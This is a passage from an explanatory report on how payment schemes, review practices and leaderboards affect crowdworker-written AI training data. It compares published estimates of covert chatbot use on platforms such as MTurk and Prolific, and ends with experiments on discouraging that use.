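| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the researchers' count, the assertive answers contained the most errors, yet the crowdworkers marked the fewest in them. Even if every error they marked was real, the crowdworkers caught no more than 57% of the errors in cautious answers and 9% of those in assertive ones. The researchers had designed the test, so they were not neutral judges. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the answers differed in content as well as tone. The figures exclude refusals. Still, the gap is large enough that I would expect a more careful study to find it too.

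This study had people rate model outputs, not write demonstrations. But a reviewer who accepts or rejects a worker's answer makes much the same judgement, and the worker can anticipate it. If reviewers reject every answer in which they notice an error, then at the rates above, switching a wrong answer from a cautious tone to an assertive one would cut its risk of rejection from 57% to 9%. Workers can learn this without knowing the figures if they notice that their hedged answers are rejected more often.

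Reviewers also tend to penalize workers who admit they don't know an answer instead of bluffing. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark errors and another rate the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. A reviewer may see "I don't know" as a refusal. Assertive answers also scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality, although this could partly be because better answers sound more confident. Longer answers scored better too, until they began to repeat themselves.

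Some evidence suggests that reviewers who judge by eye will favour chatbot text. In the same experiment, crowdworkers marked factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written texts from the source datasets, compared with 4.2% to 6.9% of the texts from each of the four models. Overall ratings were similar for people and models. The crowdworkers may have been right about the errors, but if they weren't, a human writer would face more unfair rejections than someone pasting from a chatbot.

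A rubric, or list of specific errors to check for, helps somewhat. Crowdworkers who had gone through the list gave overall ratings that tracked those errors more closely than the ratings of people who had never seen it. But they agreed with each other much less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). They also marked more factual errors in answers that belonged to a different prompt, even though the instructions said to judge facts separately from relevance. Apparently a bad first impression affected how they judged everything else on the list.

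The instructions told reviewers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, and the pay may explain why they found so few errors. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median earnings were over £13 an hour. At that rate, a reviewer would spend less than three minutes reading a prompt and two answers and looking for every type of error. A requester who wants reviewers to check facts should pay for the time it takes, and can have them record the source they used for each claim. It may also help to have one person check the facts and another judge the writing, so that a confident style influences only one of them.

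### Length rules, time limits and writing formulas

A minimum length is easy to enforce and stops people from submitting one-line answers, but it also makes using a chatbot more attractive. If a requester doubles both the minimum length and the pay for the $1, four-minute answer, a human writer needs eight minutes, while a chatbot user still needs about one. With $50 of future earnings at stake, the break-even chance of detection rises from 1.5% to 3.4%. To get thorough answers, it is better to list the points an answer must cover, which a reviewer can check and padding won't satisfy.

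A time limit pushes honest writers to skip the work whose absence a reviewer is least likely to notice. A tight limit probably does little harm on a task like handwriting recognition, where extra minutes don't help. It does the most harm to answers that need research, since nobody can tell from the text whether the writer did the research.

Contractors at data vendors have described this kind of pressure to reporters. In September 2025, Varsha Bansal reported in the *Guardian* on people who rated answers from Google's AI for a contractor called GlobalLogic. One said they had to finish dozens of tasks a day within ten minutes each, and another said the time allowed had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15. Later that month, Bansal reported in *WIRED* that more than 200 people doing this work had lost their jobs without warning. These accounts come only from raters at one company. The US Department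 of Labor also investigated Scale AI over its treatment of contractors but dropped the inquiry in May 2025, according to TechCrunch. Former workers have sued Scale AI over pay and their contractor status, but their allegations are not findings.

Sudden dismissals can hurt data quality because workers who expect them have less to lose by getting caught. If the worker who had $120 at stake over 40 hours counts on only eight more hours, the stake falls to $24. The break-even chance of detection for the $1 answer then rises from about 0.6% to 3%. A pay cut to the $12 an hour available elsewhere would leave only the item's pay at stake. Vendors that want careful work could tell people how long a project will last and pay them for part of the remaining time if it ends early.

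Writers who produce hundreds of items also develop formulas, which can be a problem even when every item is acceptable. The best-known case is SNLI, a dataset that Stanford researchers built through MTurk to train models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess which of the three kinds a sentence was from the sentence alone. It was right about 67% of the time, compared with about a third for always guessing the most common kind.

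Workers had found quick ways to write each kind of sentence. For a true one, they often replaced a detail with a general word such as "animal" or "outdoors". For a false one, they might write that nobody was there or that the person was sleeping. For a possible one, they added a detail such as a purpose or an adjective. Each sentence met the instructions and the pattern only shows up across many items, so a reviewer checking them one by one had no reason to object.

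A requester can check for formulaic writing by reading twenty answers from the same worker in a row. Repeated openings, identical structures and stock caveats are much easier to notice this way than in a random mixture of writers. The requester can also train a simple classifier to guess who wrote each answer. Everyone has some personal style, so the guesses will beat chance, but a worker whom the classifier identifies almost every time is worth a closer look.

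### Volunteers, contests and leaderboards

Requesters sometimes try to avoid these problems by not paying per answer. The volunteers in the astronomy project did about as well as paid workers, and on the hardest graphs their marks were more often right than those of workers paid per graph or per mark. But a project that keeps score can create the same incentives as a piece rate, even without money.

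OpenAssistant was an open project to build a chatbot, and more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated its conversations, as Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) describe in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. Volunteers earned points for each task and competed on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Writing an answer earned more points than writing a prompt because it took more work. Many of the points for an answer came later, and only if other volunteers ranked it highly and didn't mark it as spam. Volunteers who collected bad marks appeared on a separate "Trollboard", which moderators used to decide whom to look at.

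The design was careful, but the volunteers still favoured easy work. Prompt-writing was so popular that the organisers had to choose by lottery which prompts to continue, and 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations never got past the first prompt. A few very active people wrote a large part of the data. Some volunteers pasted in ChatGPT answers, which the guidelines prohibited, and the organisers banned those they caught. None of them were paid, so money can't be the whole explanation for covert chatbot use. Points and rank, or wanting to help quickly, may be enough to motivate it.

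Under the guidelines, volunteers were supposed to write concise answers and ignore length when ranking them, but the page for writing an answer had a progress bar under the text box to encourage longer messages. A volunteer who had only skimmed the guidelines would still see the bar every time they wrote.

The ranking rules handled bluffing better than most. Raters were to rank an answer that admitted ignorance below a correct answer and above an incorrect one. This gives writers some reason to admit ignorance rather than make a weak guess, but only if raters notice that the guess is wrong. The guidelines told raters to research the facts and to skip an answer they couldn't judge, but skipping does not reward the writer who was honest.

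Databricks, a software company, asked its own employees to write training data for its Dolly model. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) reports that management encouraged people to submit examples and improve each other's in a "gamified" process, which let the company build the dataset without using ChatGPT. Databricks announced a contest with a large prize for the top 20 writers. ThePrint reported that the company collected about 15,000 pairs of prompts and answers from a workforce of 5,000 in 40 countries and then vetted them, and that its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, put the cost at millions of dollars. At $2 million, each pair would have cost about $133.

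Employees have some advantages as writers because they keep their salaries whatever happens to an answer, and their answers are edited by colleagues who might recognise copied text. The contest is less clearly helpful. If 20 people win and 5,000 can enter, most will realise early that they have no chance, and the proofreading experiment suggests that an unreachable target does little to improve quality. Those who still have a chance will produce more of whatever the ranking counts, which means quick answers to easy prompts if it counts submissions. Smaller prizes for everyone who passes a clear standard would probably spread the effort more evenly.

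Public credit is a cheaper reward. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on an OpenAI model that looks up answers on the web, names ten of the contractors who supplied demonstrations and comparisons in its acknowledgements. OpenAssistant also lists contributors who agreed to be named. A writer who knows in advance that their name will appear could be harmed by a scandal about the data, though the effect of this on quality is unknown.

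Shaw, Horton and Chen tested social rewards against money directly by comparing 14 schemes on MTurk. *Epistemic Crowdsourcing*, a set of slides on the work, lists schemes that included appeals to do the right thing, warnings that someone would review the answers, and competition for status. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) quotes the researchers' conclusion that two financial schemes did best. One cut the pay of workers who disagreed with others, and the other had workers predict what their peers would say. Each added almost half a correct answer to the control group's average of 2.08. The social and psychological schemes had no measurable effect. The bonuses were only about three cents, so the study is a weak test of money, and the low stakes may also have weakened the social appeals.

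Paying workers for agreeing with each other is hard to apply to writing, because two good answers can have almost no sentences in common. A vendor could pay reviewers this way without needing an expert to say which verdict was right, but I think this would be a mistake for factual accuracy. Most reviewers in the Hosking study missed most errors in assertive answers, so a reviewer who took the time to find one would often be outvoted and lose money.

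### The shortcut each scheme invites

| Terms of the job | Shortcut they invite | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per accepted answer | Skip any step that reviewers can't see | Fact checks on a random sample, and a rate based on how long careful answers take |
| Pay per word, turn or correction | Add more of whatever earns money | A cap, or a fixed sum per answer |
| Hourly pay | Work slowly, or use a chatbot and bill for the time saved | Inactivity limits and occasional observed sessions |
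| Hourly pay with a quota or timer | Drop research to keep up | A limit based on a pilot, with extra time on request |
| Pay per completed batch | Rush the last few answers | Samples from the end of each batch |
| Bonus for quality | Write to please whoever awards it | A checker who looks up the facts |
| Contest with few winners | Submit many easy answers, or give up | Smaller prizes for meeting a standard |
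| Points and leaderboards | Choose easy tasks and write what peers will like | Points that depend on later checks |
| Minimum length | Pad the answer or generate it | A list of points to cover |
| Review by general impression | Sound confident and never admit ignorance | Separate fact checks, and credit for an honest "I don't know" |

For answers that need research, hourly pay is usually the cheapest way to get the research done. For the worker in the earlier example, two minutes of fact-checking costs 50 cents and removes a 20% risk of error. Suppose a requester keeps the piece rate, reviews one answer in ten, catches every error in those answers, and pays a bonus for each reviewed answer that has none. Fact-checking then raises the worker's chance of earning a bonus by 2 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $25 to cover the 50 cents. That costs the requester an average of $2.50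 per answer, plus the cost of the reviews. An hourly rate covers the same two minutes for 50 cents.

The hourly worker could still rest instead of checking, or let a chatbot write the answer. But a worker who wants to do the job properly can now spend two minutes checking without losing pay, unless the vendor adds a quota that takes those two minutes away.

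## How often workers submit AI-written text

Estimates of how often online workers use chatbots on paid tasks range from 1% to more than 80%. The researchers used different platforms, tasks and methods of identifying chatbot use, and some counted workers while others counted submissions. Nearly all of the evidence comes from research platforms, where people mostly answer surveys. The only evidence about contractors who produce training data is what they have told reporters, which gives no rate.

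### Summaries in 2023

The Mechanical Turk study of medical summaries was one of the first attempts to estimate how often workers submit AI-written text. Around 1 June 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues collected summaries from 44 workers and kept 46 summaries after removing duplicates. They trained a classifier on summaries people wrote for the same task before ChatGPT existed and on 320 summaries ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. The classifier correctly labeled 97% to 99% of the examples held back from training.

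The classifier labelled 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as AI-written with a cutoff at 50% probability, and 15 (33%) with a cutoff at 98%. The result is usually quoted as "33–46%", which is a pair of estimates rather than a margin of error. Their 95% confidence intervals together span 20% to 61%.

Keystroke logs provided some support for the classifier's labels. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries. The classifier labelled the other five as human, but five is too few to show that it rarely mislabels human writing. Pasting alone was weak evidence of AI use, since many workers had pasted sentences from the abstract they were summarising. But 13 of the 41 summaries with pasted text shared little wording with the abstract, and the classifier labelled ten of those as AI-written.

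A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) ran the task on Prolific for *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. On 3 July, 168 people each summarised one abstract for £9 an hour, again with no instructions about chatbots. Three ways of estimating the rate of LLM use from the classifier's scores gave 33%, 35% and 35%. (The journal version gives the sample as 161 in one place and 168 in another, with the same percentages.) The classifier, which did not use the keystroke logs, flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied and pasted text and 9% of the others.

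These rates are probably close to the highest an ordinary task would have produced in 2023. The researchers chose summarising because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

Later in July they gave the task to another 720 Prolific workers, most of them under conditions meant to discourage chatbot use. For the group of about 80 who faced no such conditions, estimates of chatbot use ranged from 11% to 28% depending on the method. The classifier's estimate was 27.6%. In a follow-up survey, 15.8% admitted to using a chatbot, and only 10.9% left strong evidence of it, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting in bits of ChatGPT's interface.

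A classifier trained on one task can't simply be reused on another, and general-purpose detectors do worse. The commercial detector GPTZero recognised only six of the ten ChatGPT summaries that Veselovsky's team gave it. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked four OpenAI models to pick out AI-written answers in seven surveys. Four of the surveys dated from 2021, before ChatGPT, so any answers flagged in them were presumably flagged by mistake. GPT-3.5 flagged an average of 6% of the answers in those four surveys and 31% in the three from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4's averages were 42% and 54%. In the largest of the later surveys, with 1,166 answers, GPT-3.5 flagged 49% and GPT-4 flagged 32%, less than its 2021 average. AI-written answers almost certainly became more common, but these detectors can't show by how much.

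### What workers admit

Xu and Malkin report that Zhang, Xu and Alvero (a different Zhang) found that 34% of participants in an online survey said they had used a language model. This appears to be the survey of about 800 Prolific participants described in Zulkey's article. If so, the 34% is the share who had ever used one, whether once or every day.

In July 2026, Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study on the platform, and about 11% said yes. The others took part in a list experiment, which lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own answer. Each person reads a list of statements and reports only how many are true of them. Some people's lists include the sensitive statement, and the difference in average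 count between the two groups gives the share of people for whom it is true. This came to 14%, close enough to 11% that the difference could be chance, so embarrassment doesn't seem to stop many workers from admitting AI use when asked directly.

People may still underreport because they forget. The same researchers had ChatGPT histories donated by 408 other workers who used it at least weekly, and 68% of them had used it to help with at least one submission. About 63% of the surveyed workers who answered a follow-up also used ChatGPT weekly. If the 68% rate held for those weekly users, at least 43% of all workers would have used it on a study, three or four times as many as reported it. The workers who donated their histories may not be typical, but someone who asked ChatGPT a single question two years ago may well have forgotten it or not think of it as help.

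Workers often don't admit to using AI even when other evidence suggests they did. In the second Prolific experiment, only 11 of the 31 summary writers who left strong evidence of chatbot use admitted it. Xu and Malkin told their participants that the answer wouldn't affect their pay, and all 150 people on Prolific said they had not used AI, although the researchers found signs of it in the logs for five of them. On MTurk, 39% of those who took the same survey said they had used AI.

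### Copying, pasting and typing

Software that records what people do in a web page avoids relying on their memory. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied some of the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, anyone who pasted something for each open-ended question, and anyone who admitted using AI. In a survey run in July and August 2025, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on MTurk. They had no independent record of chatbot use to check these results against. Their rule could flag someone who drafts answers in a word processor and miss someone who photographs the questions and retypes a chatbot's answers.

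A single paste is much weaker evidence. In the same study, 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once, but only 23% met the stricter test. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) write in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that up to 45% of submissions in their lab's studies were evidently shaped by a language model. But the example they describe in detail is a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Only some of those answers were obviously a chatbot's, so 45% is better treated as an upper limit.

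Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, compared what 928 Prolific participants typed with what they submitted in three studies run between May and July 2025. Their tool flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then checked each flagged case by hand to see whether the person could have typed the answer. About 9% of participants had apparently submitted answers they hadn't typed, even though the researchers had tried to discourage this. Those participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, so some may have had help from a person rather than a chatbot.

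### Chat histories matched to submissions

Sehgal and colleagues had the most direct evidence. They matched the 408 workers' ChatGPT histories to 712,930 Prolific submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. In 12,564 cases (1.76%), the worker had sent ChatGPT at least one message between starting and finishing the task. A language model read these exchanges and judged that in 7,100 cases, or 1.00% of all submissions, ChatGPT had supplied at least part of what the study asked for. This rate showed no clear rise over three years. The lead author checked 100 of the overlapping cases by hand and agreed with the model on 88.

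The language model's mistakes can't have hidden much AI use, because only 1.76% of submissions overlapped with any ChatGPT message. The missing histories from other chatbots are a bigger gap, since 76% of the workers also used one more than once a month. But those services would need to have provided nine times as much help as ChatGPT to bring the rate to 10%. The study could also have missed workers who deleted chats or kept a separate account for paid work, and there is no way to tell how many. On the other hand, it covered only people who used ChatGPT every week, who are more likely than others to use it on a task, and this would push the measured rate up.

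Twenty-one workers, 5% of the total, made 64% of the assisted submissions. They averaged about 217 each, while the other 387 workers averaged fewer than seven. Even these 21 used ChatGPT on only 5% or 6% of their own submissions. Without them, the overall rate of assisted submissions would fall from 1.00% to 0.40%.

Workers who broke rules against using AI faced no visible penalty either. In 61 assisted cases, the worker's exchange with ChatGPT included study instructions that explicitly prohibited AI. Researchers approved all 60 of the cases that had a payment decision.

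### Respondents that are software

A program can also complete a whole survey without a human. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for such programs among 5,200 respondents recruited from ten platforms. They detected programs in 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and in 1% or less on every other platform. The MTurk cases resembled traditional scripted bots more than language models.

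Prolific funded the research and supplied the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, it caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents in a test and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. A detector with that score could still miss about 2% of such agents, and far more of any kind the researchers didn't test.

### The estimates side by side

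| Study | Date and platform | Task | Evidence of chatbot use | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023, MTurk | Summarise a medical abstract | Classifier | 46 summaries | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | 3 July 2023, Prolific | Summarise a medical abstract | Classifier | 168 workers | 33–35% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | 23 July 2023, Prolific | Same, no restrictions | Classifier / admission / strong evidence | About 80 workers | 28% / 16% / 11% |
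| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Reported in 2024, Prolific | Open-ended survey questions | Workers' own account | About 800 workers | 34% had ever used one |
| Zhang and colleagues | July 2023 to June 2024, MTurk and Prolific | Open-ended survey questions | GPT-3.5 as a detector | 1,884 answers | 18–49%, depending on the survey |
| Asher and colleagues | May to July 2025, Prolific | Three behavioural studies | Keystrokes compared with the text | 928 workers | About 9% |
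| Xu and Malkin | July to August 2025, Prolific | Five-minute survey about drones | Copying and pasting, or admission | 50 workers | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | July to August 2025, MTurk | Same survey | Same | 49 workers | 84% |
| Gordon and colleagues | 2026, ten platforms | Survey | Detection of automated software | 5,200 respondents | 11–16% on MTurk, 1% or less elsewhere |
| Sehgal and colleagues | July 2026, Prolific | Any study | Workers' own account | 2,500 workers | 11–14% had ever used one |
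| Sehgal and colleagues | December 2022 to February 2026, Prolific | Any study up to two hours long | ChatGPT histories | 712,930 submissions by 408 weekly ChatGPT users | 1.0% of submissions; 68% of workers at least once |

### Why the figures range from 1% to 84%

The platform explains most of the highest rates, since Xu and Malkin's survey found a rate ten times as high on MTurk as on Prolific. Because internet addresses on MTurk were closely related, the 41 accounts they flagged there may belong to fewer than 41 people. In 2023, the summary task gave similar rates on both platforms, though the MTurk sample was small. Either the rate on MTurk has risen since then or the two methods detect different behaviour there, and the published studies don't show which.

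Differences between tasks explain part of the gap between a third and 1%. Most submissions on Prolific probably involve little writing. About 57% of the assisted submissions, or roughly 4,080, included free-form answers. Sehgal and colleagues don't report how many of the 712,930 submissions asked for such answers. If one in five did, the rate of assistance on those would be about 3%. If only one in 50 called for substantial writing, and these included all the assisted free-form answers, the rate would be about 29%, close to the classifier's estimate for the unrestricted summaries. A rate of 1% across all tasks therefore doesn't contradict a rate of about 30% on summaries, as the researchers point out.

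The result also depends heavily on whether a study counts workers or submissions. The 408 workers had made an average of about 1,750 submissions each. Someone who used a chatbot on one submission in a thousand would have an 83% chance of using it at least once over that many submissions. So 68% of workers can have used ChatGPT on a study while 99% of submissions had no help from it. In a study where each person does one task, such as the summary experiments, the two shares are the same.

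Much of the remaining difference may come from the detection method. The rate for the unrestricted summaries was 28% by classifier but only 11% by strong evidence, close to the 8% and 9% that the 2025 studies found on Prolific by looking at typing and pasting. This makes it less likely that chatbot use on Prolific fell sharply after 2023, although the table seems to show that it did. Requiring strong evidence misses people who hide their chatbot use, and classifiers flag some people who wrote their own answers, so the true rate for the summaries was probably between 11% and 28%.

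Researchers also differ in what they count as chatbot use. Sehgal and colleagues counted any case where ChatGPT supplied part of an answer, even a multiple-choice one, whether or not the study allowed it. They could see what ChatGPT wrote but not whether the worker submitted it. Xu and Malkin counted a worker if a chatbot had helped with even one open-ended answer. They also mention interviews in which 17 online participants described using chatbots more to polish answers than to create them. Polished text may still be mostly the worker's own, so these rates can overstate the share of text written by chatbots.

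### The dispute over survey contamination

In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood published a study in *PNAS* showing that AI chatbots could infiltrate online surveys. Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, told Retraction Watch that the media coverage was "a bit hyperbolic", and he and his colleagues argued that chatbots being able to infiltrate surveys doesn't mean that many people are using them to do it. Westwood had declined an invitation to join their study. He objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result, and that nobody outside the company could check its detector. Two of the Prolific study's authors worked for the company and a third had advised it. The others said the company hadn't paid them.

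In a second exchange, in 2026, Westwood and Frederick answered another group of critics in *PNAS*, describing AI contamination of surveys as "real and substantial" in their title. Rothschild, Gordon and three others replied with a preprint that questioned the evidence for this. Rothschild and Gordon had also co-authored the 2023 Prolific study that put chatbot use at about a third, one of the higher estimates. That estimate doesn't contradict the preprint, because the 2023 study measured people using chatbots to write summaries, while the preprint looked for programs completing surveys by themselves.

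The two sides could agree on the rate of chatbot use and still disagree about the harm. According to Sehgal and colleagues, Westwood and Frederick projected that AI help with 4.4% of responses would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. For a simple survey percentage, 4.4% of responses can shift the result by at most 4.4 points, and only if chatbots always give one answer and people never do. A shift of 2.3 points would mean that the two groups' answers differed by 52 points. At Sehgal's 1%, the same difference would shift the result by about half a point, which is negligible for most surveys but could change the outcome of a close one.

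For ordinary surveys on the better platforms, the measurements so far favour Westwood's critics. The linked histories don't depend on Prolific's detector, and the researchers who collected them declare no competing interests. Their case is weaker for the future because the software is changing quickly, and Gordon himself said he wouldn't feel confident predicting a couple of months ahead. Neither side measured long pieces of writing, which are what requesters buy when they commission demonstrations.

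### What AI-training contractors have told reporters

Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article on the news site 404 Media. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". According to an internal document, more than 10,000 contractors worked on such projects. Another of Cox's sources admitted to using AI for "a little boost" and shared what they presented as a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a vendor that had employed two of the three, said that its contracts ban language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. These contractors mainly reviewed and rated ChatGPT's answers, so the article is better evidence about ratings than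 about demonstrations.

Other workers described the same thing to *New Scientist*, according to HuffPost Greece's summary of the interviews. "Alice" said the practice was widespread, that every company she had worked for prohibited it, and that only the most careless people got caught. "Bob" had used AI himself before his employer promoted him to a job that included catching others. Monitoring software took random screenshots, some of which showed ChatGPT open in another tab or desktop folders with incriminating names. He said management's attitude ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban. "Carol", whose work is the closest of the three to writing demonstrations, began by having a chatbot check her work against the guidelines because she was afraid of losing her income. Later she passed everything through one, and she now creates scenarios with one model and the accompanying files with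 another.

These accounts can't establish a rate, because reporters look for people who have used AI, and people who haven't have less reason to come forward. One contractor told Cox that colleagues often post examples in Slack and ask whether they are AI, and that the answer is usually yes. But people post only the examples that already look suspicious. Dismissals are no better as a measure, because they depend on how many AI users get caught. If a vendor with 10,000 contractors dismissed 200 for using AI, 2% of the workforce could have used it and all been caught, or 40% could have used it and only one in 20 been caught.

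### How much carries over to demonstrations

None of the studies in the table sampled a dataset that a company had bought for fine-tuning. The summary experiments are the closest match, since an ordinary demonstration, like a summary, is free text that a worker can get by pasting a prompt into a chatbot. When prompts are simple, workers are unmonitored and there is no rule about chatbots, a rate between 10% and 35% is a reasonable starting assumption. The 1% figure is a poor guide because it is an average over hundreds of thousands of tasks where a chatbot would hardly have helped.

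Commercial projects differ from those experiments in ways that both lower and raise the rate. Many vendors ban chatbots and monitor screens, and a contractor with weeks of work ahead has more to lose than someone writing one summary. Specialist questions may also be too hard for a chatbot to answer well, although a reviewer may not notice a bad answer. But demonstration writers do similar tasks for days or weeks, and Carol's account suggests that people who start by checking their work with a chatbot can end up using it for everything.

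When workers stay on the same project for weeks, the share of AI-written text can also exceed the share of workers who submit it. Suppose 100 writers are paid per answer, and five of them have a chatbot write every answer. If an honest answer takes four minutes and a chatbot answer takes one, those five can each submit four times as many answers as the others in the same hours. They would produce 20 of every 115 answers, or about 17% of the dataset. A cap on how many answers each person can submit would bring this down towards 5%.

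An average rate is also a poor guide to how much of a small dataset is AI-written, because a few people account for most of the use. If each writer has a 5% chance of using a chatbot for everything, a team of ten has a 60% chance of including no such writer. If the team includes at least one, and everyone submits the same number of demonstrations, at least a tenth of the demonstrations will be AI-written. A requester who buys a thousand demonstrations from the team can't tell from a published rate whether it included such a writer.

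## Discouraging covert chatbot use

Requesters can choose where to recruit and whom to keep, ask workers not to use chatbots, make chatbots harder to use, monitor the writing and punish people who break the rule. In the largest experiment so far, a clear request combined with a technical obstacle cut estimated chatbot use by nearly half. Most of these measures also burden people who write their own answers. The alternative is to let workers use a model openly and pay them to check its output.

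### Platform and workers

The choice of platform probably matters most, since Xu and Malkin's survey found ten times as much chatbot use on MTurk as on Prolific. The gap appeared even though they admitted only people with approval ratings above 98% on both sites. Written rules don't explain it either. According to *How to Detect and Safeguard Against AI in Online Surveys*, a guide from WULab at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, MTurk requires workers to use their own judgement and forbids scripts. Prolific reminds people not to use language models unless a study permits them. Prolific also says it checks identities when people join and looks for signs of AI use during studies, but this is the company's description of its own product.

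Within a platform, a requester can choose workers by their record. Sehgal and colleagues recommend vetting workers by combining quality signals from many studies, which makes sense when a few people account for most of the chatbot use. WULab suggests using a first task to assess quality and inviting those who do well to the main study.

For demonstrations, the first stage could be a supervised, paid writing session, which would also supply a sample to compare with later work. The session would be less useful for predicting occasional chatbot use. Even the heaviest users in the Prolific records used ChatGPT on only about 5% of their submissions. Someone who uses a chatbot at that rate has a 60% chance of completing ten unsupervised trial items without using it.

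### Asking people not to use chatbots

Most researchers who expect the problem rely on warnings. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mainly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed chatbot answers in their data. Thirty-one of those 44 had taken precautions, and 21 of the 31 had warned workers about chatbots. Ten had expected the problem and done nothing, half of them because they didn't know what to do. (Nine of the 155 admitted using AI on the survey itself.)

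Veselovsky and colleagues tested requests and obstacles together in their second Prolific experiment, on 23 July 2023. They randomly divided 720 workers into nine groups of about 80 and asked everyone to summarise a medical abstract. The groups differed in two ways.

The researchers varied the wording of the instructions, among other things. One version said only that they expected high-quality summaries and would inspect some of them. Another indirectly discouraged AI use by asking workers to write "the best human generated responses possible" in their own words. The third said that it was important not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and that the researchers would be monitoring for their use.

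The researchers also varied the page. Some workers saw the abstract as ordinary text, some saw it as an image, and some had a page that blocked copying and pasting. The researchers then used their classifier to estimate chatbot use in each group.

| Instructions | Ordinary page | Abstract as an image | Copying and pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
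| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle lowered the estimated rate of chatbot use from 27.6% to about 16%. The direct request alone lowered it to 24.0%, a drop well within the margin of error for groups of 80. The indirect request lowered it by about two points on average, which could easily be chance.

On the ordinary page, 15.8% of workers admitted using a chatbot when there was no request not to, and 3.0% did after a direct request. The share who left strong evidence of chatbot use fell less, from 10.9% to 7.1%, so the request may have changed what workers were willing to admit more than what they did. Most of the workers who left strong evidence denied using a chatbot, even though the researchers had promised that an admission would not affect their pay or account.

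The direct request combined a rule with a threat of monitoring, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Xu and Malkin tried a request without a threat. A separate page at the start of their Prolific survey explained that the study needed real people's opinions, asked participants not to use AI tools (including Grammarly, a writing assistant), and asked them to agree. The number of participants flagged fell from 4 of 50 to none. Chance would produce a gap that wide about 12% of the time, even before any correction for the number of comparisons they made. Some participants may also have switched to methods the logs don't record. WULab's guide repeats Prolific's claim that clear reminders can cut AI-assisted answers by more than 60%, a larger effect than the independent experiment found for a request alone.

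The indirect request may have failed because it was too vague. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy their sentences can sincerely believe the result is in their own words. A rule for demonstration writers should therefore list the doubtful cases, such as grammar checkers, machine translation, AI summaries in search results, and asking a chatbot for ideas.

Requests not to use chatbots have side effects too. Rilla and colleagues warn that reminders can make people self-conscious or suspicious of other participants. The direct request tested by Veselovsky and colleagues also seems to have lowered quality. Among summaries that the classifier judged to be human, those written after the request kept 6.2% fewer key terms from the abstract.

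There are at least three possible reasons for this. Some summaries in the other groups may have had chatbot help that the classifier missed. Workers who were worried about an accusation may also have rephrased more, and the measure favours summaries that reuse the abstract's wording. Finally, the direct request replaced the sentence about expecting high quality and inspecting the summaries. A requester can avoid this by including both sentences.

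Asking people not to use AI also affects browser agents, which are programs that operate web pages for a user. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin ran three of these agents on their survey. On the ordinary version, Anthropic's Claude completed 17 of 30 attempts and Perplexity's agent completed 21, while Google's Gemini refused every time. On the version that asked people not to use AI, Claude completed none and Perplexity's agent completed seven. These products change quickly, and the request doesn't reach a chatbot when a worker copies only the prompt into it. But the request is easy to add to every page where people write.

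### Making chatbots harder to use

Obstacles also make the remaining use harder to detect. In the group with a direct request and no pasting, the measure based on strong evidence fell to zero, but the classifier still estimated chatbot use at 15.8%. One of the measure's two tests looks for traces that ChatGPT's web page leaves in pasted text, so it doesn't work when pasting is blocked. Showing the prompt as an image is also much less effective now that chatbots can read images.

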